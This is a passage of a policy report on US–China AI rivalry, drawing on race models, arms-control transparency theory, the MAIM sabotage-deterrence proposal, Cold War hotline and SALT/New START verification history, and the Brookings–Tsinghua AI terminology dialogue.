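The effect of a wide gap can also depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind does not use the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this work as finding that a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. Evidence of a large American lead might therefore reassure Chinese leaders if they thought they could live with the result, but provoke them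 if they expected the United States to use the lead against China.

### Openness that exposes a state to attack

The rivals cannot negotiate in any of these models. Arms control would give information another use, because a state that can see whether its rival is keeping a promise can more safely keep its own. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states so seldom manage this, given that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. A government could in principle address fears of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse because the inspectors would see too much.

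For an agreement to work, the inspected state must be open enough for its rival to catch it cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also keep enough hidden that the rival would not rather use what it learns to attack or build better weapons (the security requirement). A deal is possible only if some level of openness satisfies both.

A simplified example shows how inspections that deter cheating can also encourage an attack. Let q be the probability that inspectors detect a secret weapons programme. The inspected state gains 4 if it cheats undetected and loses 6 if it is caught, so it will comply when 6q is at least 4(1 − q), or when q is at least 0.4. The inspecting state gets 5 from keeping the deal and 2 + 5q from attacking with what its inspectors learned, so it does better by attacking once q passes 0.6. Both states will therefore keep the agreement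 if q is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Now suppose the weapons are in the same buildings as the air defence headquarters. Each visit reveals more, and an attack is worth 2 + 10q. Attacking becomes attractive once q passes 0.3, but the inspected state will cheat unless q reaches 0.4. So no level of inspection prevents both cheating and an attack, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two rivals would always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon. With perfect inspection, a state that cheated would face the same response as it would without an agreement, so its rival would risk nothing by agreeing to a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

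Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and he slept in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. He had reason to fear inspections, since the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

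The recordings are strong evidence because the speakers had no foreign audience to impress. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without this conflict between openness and security, the United States could have verified that Iraq was complying, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This claim is less certain because it assumes American leaders would have accepted proof of disarmament while they still wanted Saddam gone.

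Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of one without sending inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with that, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain did not want anyone to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried that inspections would teach Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines.

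The Cold War negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in Europe show that the design of an inspection can affect whether rivals accept it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but later realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. It then offered a narrower plan, with inspections at a single production facility and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had decided that their generals objected more to hide incompetence than to protect the country. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

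The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examined account for nearly 40 percent of military spending over the past two centuries, though they do not claim that the conflict between openness and security caused all of it. They chose the cases for their variety, and officials who dislike arms control may cite security as an excuse. Still, states in these cases consistently agreed to limit the arms they could count from outside, and accepted inspectors only when the inspectors would learn little else.

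AI looks difficult by this standard. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because they are small and resemble civilian products, and the same is true of AI models. Satellites cannot show what a data centre is training, so inspectors would need access to the work inside. That makes an AI inspection riskier than a missile count, because inspectors might learn how to reproduce the model, while knowing how many missiles a country has does not help a rival build one.

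A neutral inspector could report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else secret. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and any country has reason to hesitate because the United States used the inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Four years after *The Age of AI*, Eric Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Their proposal describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which exposure to attack keeps the peace (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return.

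The argument starts with a country that seems close to superintelligence. Its rival may expect it either to dominate the world or to lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives the rival a reason to wreck the project. It could start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If each government expects this response, neither gains anything by rushing ahead, so both hold back. In the payoff example, the threat lowers the payoff from racing while the rival holds back.

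If this works, neither government has to trust the other or believe what it says about its plans. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the threat should slow both countries, whereas a country in a race tries to slow its rival while speeding up its own work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also call for transparency and inspections.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of this kind may arise by default. It cites past sabotage, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that states will attack a dangerous weapons project. They are weaker evidence for deterrence, because in none of them did two comparable powers hold back for fear of what each could do to the other's project, and North Korea built a bomb despite the attacks.

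The paper adds that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it. Coe and Vaynman argue that information makes agreement harder when it helps a rival attack. MAIM instead requires each country to remain open to attack, because a country that could protect its AI project could also race without fear of sabotage. Yet each country has an obvious reason to hide and defend its own project while it looks for weaknesses in the other's.

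*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's work is harder than the proposal acknowledges. A government could miss a real bid for superintelligence or mistake a harmless project for one, and even a good warning system could produce many false alarms. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a bid for superintelligence, and the warning signs appear in 90 percent of such bids and 10 percent of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, the signs would appear in 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. A government that attacked whenever it saw the signs would be wrong about two times in three.

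Better information would reduce these errors, but the two governments would still have to know what to look for. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that the limits a country must not cross are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Nuclear deterrence had clearer limits because a missile launch is a distinct event, whereas AI progress is a series of improvements, and a government might not know until afterwards which ones mattered.

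MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. An attacker might destroy a data centre, but the engineers would still know how to train the model, and copies of their work might survive elsewhere. If an attack delays the project by only a few weeks, the threat of one will not deter a government that expects to gain a permanent advantage. Because the stakes are so high and the facts so uncertain, MIRI expects each side's view of whether to attack to be so volatile that a single intelligence report could change it.

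Even successful deterrence could fail suddenly as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI may improve computer security and surveillance enough to defeat covert sabotage. The only threat left would then be a missile strike, and a country that had relied on covert cyberattacks would have to choose between accepting its rival's lead and risking a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restating the claim that no superpower would sit by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent one. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the right measures could turn that temptation into deterrence. MIRI agrees that states cannot be expected to remain passive. This is a good argument for preparing for sabotage, since the alternative may be attacks without agreed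 limits. It does not show that those preparations would produce a stable peace, especially while neither side can tell how close the other is to a permanent lead.

### Which information helps

Information about a rival's lead has the least predictable effect. It calms a race when the gap is wide and enmity is moderate, but it can make two close rivals reckless if both expect a small advantage to be decisive. A state considering sabotage can also use it to decide when to attack and, if it includes the location of the work, where. Two governments could avoid some of these risks by discussing what their systems can do without continually updating each other on who is ahead.

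A leader can also share knowledge without revealing the size of its lead. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader gives it other technical discoveries in return.

Knowing a rival's intentions can matter more than knowing its position, because it can change how much each side minds losing. In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, lower enmity always reduces the risk. For two teams with µ = 2 that each know only their own capability, the risk is 33 percent when enmity, e, is 1. If they reveal their capabilities in talks and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 42 percent. But if the talks also persuade each team that it could live with the other's success, so that e falls to 0.5, the risk drops to 23 percent. Intentions are hard to prove, as was B's claim that its laboratories were idle, and even a sincere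 promise may not bind a government's successor.

Information about a rival's safety practices has a different effect, because losing to a careful rival is less frightening. With e at 0.5, letting a completely safe rival win is worth 0.5 to a team, while letting a rival with a safety level of 0.2 win is worth only 0.1. The team therefore has more to gain from overtaking the careless rival, even at some risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found that a democracy would choose less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, assuming that autocracies mind disasters less. Evidence that a rival takes precautions can therefore make it easier to take precautions at home, but evidence that it doesn't may make it harder.

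Safety practices are easier to demonstrate than intentions, and a government can describe many of them without revealing how far ahead it is. It could explain who has the authority to shut down a dangerous system, or how it investigates an accident. It needs to be more careful with details, because if it describes a new test for models that can break into power grids, its rival learns that it expects to have such a model, and perhaps that it already does.

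## How did nuclear rivals learn about each other's forces and agree on terms?

American and Soviet officials spent much of the Cold War working out how much detail they could safely give each other. In 1963 they agreed on a direct line for emergency messages. By the late 1980s they were letting each other's officers inspect missile bases. Most of what they disclosed was information the other side could already see or would soon have discovered.

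### A line for emergencies

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send and translate. While the White House was still drafting an answer to one letter, a tougher one arrived, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (Watt, 2023) traces the hotline to these difficulties. The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and each promised to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The teletype link ran over cable and radio circuits until the two sides added satellites in 1971, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, so each side translated the messages it received.

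The hotline agreement did not oblige either government to disclose anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline* quotes the American view that the line should be kept for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped broader measures would follow.

The hotline proved useful during the Six-Day War. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. American carrier planes took off towards the fighting, and Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. The message gave Soviet commanders an innocent explanation for flights they might otherwise have misread, though nobody can show that they would have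 acted on the mistake.

Both governments evidently valued the hotline. *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977), a Pentagon paper from the National Security Archive, rated it the fastest and most direct link in an emergency, and the two sides agreed three times to modernise it. But the hotline could not guarantee that messages were true. When Jimmy Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops.

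### American figures for Soviet weapons

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 without an agreed agenda. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), a chapter by Yuri Nazarkin, who later led the Soviet delegation in the talks on reducing strategic arms, includes a colleague's account of the disagreement. In that account, the Americans mainly wanted to limit missile defences, where the Soviet Union was making progress, while the Soviets wanted to limit offensive weapons, where the United States was far ahead. The two sides did not agree to work on both until May 1971.

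The American delegation began by describing its own forces in detail, and Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* suggested that this candour probably surprised the Soviets. The Soviets did not describe theirs in return, and for most of the talks the two delegations discussed Soviet weapons using American estimates and names.

The draft allowed the Soviet Union 62 modern submarines with 950 missile launchers. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, the American record of a Kremlin meeting on 25 May 1972, the day before the signing, Henry Kissinger reminds his hosts that the figure of 62 came from him. American officials had added the submarines they thought the Soviet Union had to those it could build by trading in older submarines and missiles. Kissinger gave the total to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and Brezhnev later handed Kissinger a paper listing 62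 submarines and 950 launchers.

The two sides still disagreed about the point at which the Soviet Union would have to start retiring an old launcher for each new one. The threshold was 740 launchers, so it mattered which launchers were counted. Leonid Smirnov, a deputy premier, asked what Kissinger meant by "H-class", the American name for an older type of nuclear-powered submarine with three missiles. After Kissinger explained, Smirnov said the Soviet figure had always included these submarines.

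His answer meant that the 740 included thirty old missiles, so the Soviet Union would need to retire 240 old missiles instead of 210 to have 950 modern ones. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that until then neither he nor the American negotiators in Helsinki had understood the Soviet position.

Soviet diplomats knew little about their own country's weapons. According to a transcript held by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin told a conference after the Cold War that the Foreign Ministry did not know the Soviet names for the weapons. In his telegrams to Moscow, he called one bomber the "Backfire", a Western code name, and the only picture he ever saw of it was in an American magazine. He sometimes questioned American officials to find out what his own side was doing.

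Soviet generals wanted to keep Soviet civilian negotiators uninformed about Soviet weapons. *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974) describes a session at which the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, could not remember whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. The SS-9 was far larger. General Nikolai Ogarkov corrected him, and later asked an American delegate to stop being so specific about Soviet hardware, since such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues".

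American satellites, which had ended the missile gap scare in 1961, let Washington present figures for Soviet forces that Moscow could accept or dispute without formally revealing a secret. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of SALT I that froze offensive missiles, also depended on satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", the diplomatic term for satellites and similar equipment, and not to hide weapons from them.

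SALT I gave both governments a shared count of missiles, but people who knew roughly how many there were still disagreed about what they were for. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B reviewed the American intelligence, and its report emphasized the view that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that the outcome of such an attack would have been too uncertain to give the Soviet Union any real political advantage.

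### Rules for ships

On the day Smirnov asked about H-class submarines, the heads of the two naval delegations signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, also in Moscow. American and Soviet warships had been following each other at close range for years. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships two days in a row.

The agreement required captains to keep clear of one another, not to aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and to use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. It did not limit the number of ships or where they could go on the high seas. The navies also set up a channel for complaints and met every year to review them. A captain had to reveal only his next manoeuvre, which the other ship would see within minutes anyway. Both navies were risking their own crews, and their officers already shared the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions.

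Naval officials later reported fewer dangerous encounters. Their figures came from the navies, and relations were improving in the early 1970s for other reasons, so the agreement may not be the only cause. The navies also kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, when most other military contacts had broken down, which is better evidence of the agreement's value.

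Despite the agreement, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988. The Americans were claiming a right of innocent passage, which lets a ship cross another country's coastal waters if it does nothing threatening. Soviet rules allowed foreign warships such passage only in certain lanes. In September 1989 the two governments signed a common interpretation of the right, which removed the legal basis for the dispute.

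### Questions behind closed doors

SALT I also created a Standing Consultative Commission, which met at least twice a year to discuss doubts about compliance. A closed U.S. Senate hearing in 1979 heard from two men who had led the American side, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim. The printed record includes a State Department report on the disputes that the commission had handled:

- **New silos.** In 1973 the United States found the Soviet Union digging missile silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have broken the freeze if they held missiles. Soviet officials said they were protected control posts. American intelligence gradually confirmed this, and Washington closed the matter in 1977.
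- **A radar test.** In 1973 and 1974 an air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, as a forbidden missile defence would. The Soviets denied that they had tested it for this purpose. The activity stopped soon after the Americans complained.
- **Late dismantling.** By early 1976 the Soviet Union was supposed to have dismantled 51 old launchers and had not finished 41 of them. Soviet officials admitted it before the Americans raised the subject. They promised to finish by 1 June, and did.

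Buchheim told the senators that every Soviet practice Washington had questioned over the previous four years had either stopped or turned out to be harmless. He had a reason to say so, because the administration was asking the Senate to approve a second treaty. He also said that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance, which makes them weak evidence of how the commission would have handled serious cheating. Still, Howard Stoertz, another official at the hearing, thought the admission about the launchers must have been difficult for the Soviets and needed approval at the very top.

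Secrecy helped the commission, which could publish its proceedings only if both sides agreed. Buchheim said that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but resented such accusations in public. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* cites an earlier example from the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart. She argues that Khrushchev was ready to pursue better relations in 1960, and would have continued even after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, if President Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted America's ability to spy on him. But secrecy also made it harder to reassure the public. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that people would believe a specific accusation sooner than a general assurance that the commission had dealt with it.

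Every question raised in the commission had to relate to a term of an existing agreement. Buchheim told the senators that an official could not simply ask the other side to explain its activities, because questions of that kind "would lead to madness". *The Age of AI* proposes something close to this open-ended questioning, and Buchheim's experience suggests that a government will find general questions easier to refuse than questions about a promise it has made.

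SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, went further by requiring each government to declare how many weapons it had in ten categories, such as submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers, and to update the numbers at every regular session of the commission. The two sides no longer had to rely on American estimates alone, and if a declared figure differed from a satellite count, either side could ask about that specific difference. Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. It never entered into force, so the routine updates were never properly tested.

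### Inspectors and notices

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. The centres handled routine notices, such as a planned missile test or the arrival of inspectors, while the hotline served leaders in an emergency. The other side's radars will detect a test launch, and an officer who already knows its date and place is less likely to mistake it for an attack. Such notices became so ordinary that it is hard to measure how much danger they removed.

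The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in December 1987. It eliminated nearly 2,700 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each government listed where its missiles were, and foreign inspectors checked the lists and watched crews destroy the missiles. A complete ban was easier to verify than a limit, since any banned missile found later would be a violation. Routine inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a new missile within the banned range. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

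New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two governments exchanged full lists of their strategic forces twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Each missile had a unique identifying number. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, and on some visits they chose a missile and counted its warheads. By early 2023, they had carried out more than 300 inspections, and the governments had exchanged over 25,000 notices.

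A few visits can deter cheating because the inspected side does not know which missile the inspectors will choose. Suppose a country lies about the number of warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors check ten missiles at random each year. They have about a 65 percent chance of catching at least one false count in the first year (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and about an 88 percent chance within two years. The inspectors learn how many warheads a missile carries, but very little about how it works.

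### The end of New START

Verification ended years before the limits on weapons did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to The Republic. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, saying he could not let Americans into Russian nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, notices and telemetry (the signals a missile transmits during a test), and the United States did the same, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. Both governments had accepted inspections for years. Russia now refused them because it saw the United States as a party to a war against it, not because they had become more revealing.

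New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump declined and said experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that his administration wanted talks to include China. Within a week, Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Wolf (2026), who cites the Associated Press.

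Accounts from that month differ about what would follow. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentioned reports that the two countries had agreed to keep talking. Russia's promise was harder to check than the treaty had been, because satellites can be used to count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile.

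### A heavy missile that nobody defined

The SALT I Interim Agreement had relied on a word that the two sides understood differently. It barred both countries from converting launchers for "light" intercontinental missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans worried about heavy missiles because they could carry more or larger warheads, and so threaten American missiles in their silos. They tried and failed to negotiate a maximum volume for light missiles. After the Soviet delegation refused to accept a common definition, the American delegation stated on the last day of the talks that the United States would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy.

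The largest light missile was the Soviet SS-11, at roughly 70 cubic metres. In April 1973 the Soviet Union began testing and then deployed the SS-19, which was considerably larger than the SS-11 but smaller than the SS-9. Graybeal told the Senate that the Soviets had known the SS-19's size all along and had refused to define a heavy missile for that reason. A Soviet adviser had mentioned during the talks that a bigger missile was coming. The Americans complained in early 1975, after a long analysis of the missile's volume and arguments within their government. The State Department conceded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. Graybeal said the American statement about heavy missiles "clearly had no effect".

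The Americans did get a numerical limit in a separate rule on silo size. They first accepted a Soviet text that ruled out any increase. At the Kremlin meeting on 25 May, Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed forbidding only a "substantial" increase. Kissinger wanted to define the permitted increase as 10 to 15 percent. Smirnov replied that "being over-specific will not be too appropriate" and asked what would happen if a silo grew by 15½ percent. The next day both sides accepted Kissinger's figure, but it still allowed much larger increases in volume. A silo that is 15 percent wider has 32 percent more volume, and if it is also 15 percent deeper, it has 52 percent more. The rule kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos but did not keep out the SS-19.

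The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, closed both gaps. It capped the increase in a silo's volume at 32 percent. It also defined a heavy missile as one that weighed more at launch, or could carry more weight towards a target, than the heaviest light missile already deployed. That missile was the SS-19, so the Americans got a clear definition only by allowing the weapon they had tried to prevent. They also said they would use a launch weight of 90,000 kilograms as the dividing line for their own new light missile, but they did not say that the SS-19 weighed that much. The Soviets did not comment, and Graybeal warned the senators not to take that silence for agreement.

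To avoid confusion over names, SALT II also recorded what each side called the same weapon. The bomber the Soviets called the Tupolev-95, for example, was the one the Americans called the Bear. When a weapon had no visible feature that could define it, negotiators sometimes required that one be added. The Soviet Union would have to alter 31 tanker aircraft so that they looked different in satellite images from bombers of the same type.

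Missiles with several independently aimed warheads were harder to count, because satellite images cannot show what is inside a nose cone. The negotiators therefore based the count on flight tests, which each side could observe. Once a country had tested a type of missile with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, whatever it actually carried. Every launcher in two Soviet missile areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, also counted as holding a missile of this kind. These rules overstated some forces, but they gave both sides the same count.

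Precise wording can also make evasion possible. General Edward Rowny, a negotiator who came to oppose SALT II, describes an American concession on telemetry as a "Catch 22" in an oral history published as the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He says the Soviets promised not to encrypt test data covered by the treaty's provisions but would not extend those provisions to the data the Americans wanted to see.

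### Two nuclear glossaries

American and Soviet negotiators defined their terms because they had treaties to write. The United States and China have never concluded a treaty limiting their nuclear weapons, so experts tried to agree on the vocabulary first. In 2008 the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms-control scientists jointly produced a nuclear security glossary that matches about 1,000 English and Chinese terms, without committing their governments.

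Words that are standard translations of each other can still differ in meaning. The usual Chinese translation of "deterrence" is *weishe*, which can also cover threats intended to make a rival do something. English-speaking strategists have a separate word for that, "compellence". An American who hears that China's missiles exist for *weishe* may assume a purely defensive purpose when the speaker means something broader.

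The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) set up a working group led by China and published the second glossary, with more than 200 terms, in 2015. All five had to approve each entry. This requirement favours technical terms over disputed ones, since governments can agree on what enriched uranium is long before they agree on what makes a nuclear balance stable. Agreeing on definitions also does not settle which weapons a country would give up.

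Both glossaries can help interpreters and unofficial talks, but no treaty between Washington and Beijing has yet depended on them. This makes them hard to compare with the definitions in SALT II, which negotiators wrote after a damaging dispute, knowing that each side's weapons designers would look for gaps. A definition is easier to write when nobody has a reason to evade it, and the fact that it has lasted is then much weaker evidence that it would work in a treaty.

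### The case for vague wording

The two sides might have reached no agreement on offensive weapons in 1972 if they had insisted on defining a "heavy" missile. The Soviets were unwilling to give up the SS-19, and the Americans could not openly accept it. Leaving the word undefined let them freeze the number of launchers and return to the question later. Kissinger had used the same technique with China three months earlier, in the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972. The United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait held that there is only one China, without saying that it agreed. This wording allowed the two governments to begin dealing with each other despite their incompatible positions on Taiwan.

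Nazarkin describes a less successful case from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed tests of Ronald Reagan's space-based missile defences outside a laboratory. At their Washington summit, the leaders promised to observe the treaty "as signed in 1972", while carrying out whatever research and testing it permitted. Each side read this as support for its own position. Nazarkin calls the wording a "lip-stick compromise" that solved nothing, and the dispute continued to block the talks on strategic weapons.

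In December 1989 the United States also tried openness, showing eight Soviet scientists two laboratories working on the project without asking for a visit in return. At one, the head of an experiment devoted most of his welcoming speech to a Soviet guest, Professor Teplyakov, whose published research had made the work possible. The scientists were fascinated, but Nazarkin, who accompanied them, says the visit had no effect on the Soviet position.

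The two governments got past the dispute by agreeing to state their disagreement publicly and leave it unresolved. In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped demanding a binding American promise and reserved the right to leave a new treaty if the United States broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Both governments could then sign the new treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in 1991. Russia did not use its right to leave when the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

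In these cases, vague wording helped most when neither side expected to act on the disputed meaning soon, and did the most harm when one side already had a plan that the wording would allow, as the Soviet Union did with the SS-19. Exceptions can also cause trouble. In the radar dispute, the Soviets defended themselves by citing an exemption that the Americans had written into their own statement.

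### Did Moscow negotiate only as an equal?

ChinaTalk gives a less hopeful account, in which serious negotiation began only when the Soviet Union had nearly matched American nuclear forces. Before that, an agreement would have required Moscow to accept permanent inferiority, and Washington had little reason to give up its lead. In 1967, when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up a race in missile defences, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and aggression was not.

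The timing of the SALT talks is consistent with parity having mattered, but Moscow accepted the hotline in 1963, while it was still far behind, and signed a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests with Washington that summer. Neither agreement fixed the ratio between the two arsenals. Parity therefore seems to have mattered for limits on forces and the detailed data that came with them, but not for reducing the risk of an accident. If that holds for AI, a Chinese government that thinks it is behind may refuse to discuss limits but still accept a way to report accidents.

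### What AI lacks

The early nuclear talks could proceed without much honesty because one side had satellites. If Soviet negotiators had refused to discuss their submarines, the Americans would still have known roughly how many there were. Neither Washington nor Beijing has an equally good independent estimate of what the other's AI models can do, so neither can offer a reliable figure for the other to correct. A false declaration would also be harder to detect.

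The SALT definitions also applied to weapons that stayed in use for years. The two sides agreed on a definition of a heavy missile six years after the first test of the SS-19, and the definition was still useful because the missile was still deployed. ChinaTalk estimates that a new capability generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield during the Cold War, while AI developers produce new ones every few months. A treaty that defined a dangerous model by its size or test scores could be out of date within months.

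By the 1970s both superpowers also knew that they could destroy each other and that more missiles would not change that. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar plateau. ChinaTalk calls the idea that either country would restrain its own AI development before such a plateau absurd, but considers talks about mutual transparency worth having. The hotline and the rules for ships are the better precedents for such talks, because the two sides did not have to agree on who was ahead or how many weapons each had.

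## Which AI terms do Washington and Beijing use differently?

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. The participants soon found that they could not be sure what the other side meant by its main terms, so the two teams started writing down their definitions, years before their governments had an agreement on AI. Brookings (2024) published the American team's definitions on 30 August 2024, with links to the Chinese team's.

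### Two glossaries instead of one

The two teams wrote parallel glossaries instead of a common one, so readers can see where their definitions differ. According to Brookings, the purpose is to understand precisely what the other side means when it uses a term. A common glossary would have required both teams to approve every entry, as the five nuclear powers had to do for theirs.

Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS who joined the terminology working group in 2023, defended this approach at an event recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). She said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control", it was looking for a definition and also working out how each country's technical traditions and view of risk shaped what the phrase meant there.

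Others have described the result as more unified. The China Daily article *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025) reported that the dialogue had produced a "shared glossary". Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, called it a "common glossary". An official who believes these descriptions may think the experts have settled a disagreement that they have only recorded.

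The first version of the glossary mostly covered weapons, command and basic AI terms. The two sides proposed 20 risk-related terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine American definitions in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The additions include "loss of control" and "strategic stability". None of the American definitions is official, although the experts took many of them from government publications.

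The American team had no equivalent for some terms. Its entry for "intelligent weapons" quotes a technical definition of intelligence in unmanned systems rather than defining the weapons themselves. Chinese military writers regularly describe future war as "intelligentised", while the Pentagon prefers to talk about autonomy.

The participants think the work was worthwhile. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, was most impressed by early memos in which each side explained how it thought AI systems could fail. People in both capitals had argued that there was no point in being careful at home because the other side did not understand the dangers and would rush ahead. Meserole believes the memos helped answer that argument. His view fits the race models, in which losing to a careful rival is less frightening.

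Forrest went further and credited the glossary with helping to bring about the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The glossary came out three months before the statement, which is weak evidence that it had any influence. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said only that the experts had agreed on the same principle and that the presidents had endorsed it. Qian Xiao, the deputy director of CISS, claimed mutual understanding and trust "among our experts" and admitted that tension between the governments had limited progress. All of them took part in the project they were judging, and trust among experts does not show that officials use the definitions.

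### Four terms compared

The table compares the American experts' definitions with the Chinese government's own usage, which is more authoritative than an expert glossary but often less precise. The Chinese column draws on a position paper that China submitted to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in April 2018, an AI governance framework that a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2024, and Xi's remarks to Donald Trump in 2026. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) reports his remarks at their White House talks in September, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports those at their Shenzhen meeting in November.

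| Term | American experts | Chinese government | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
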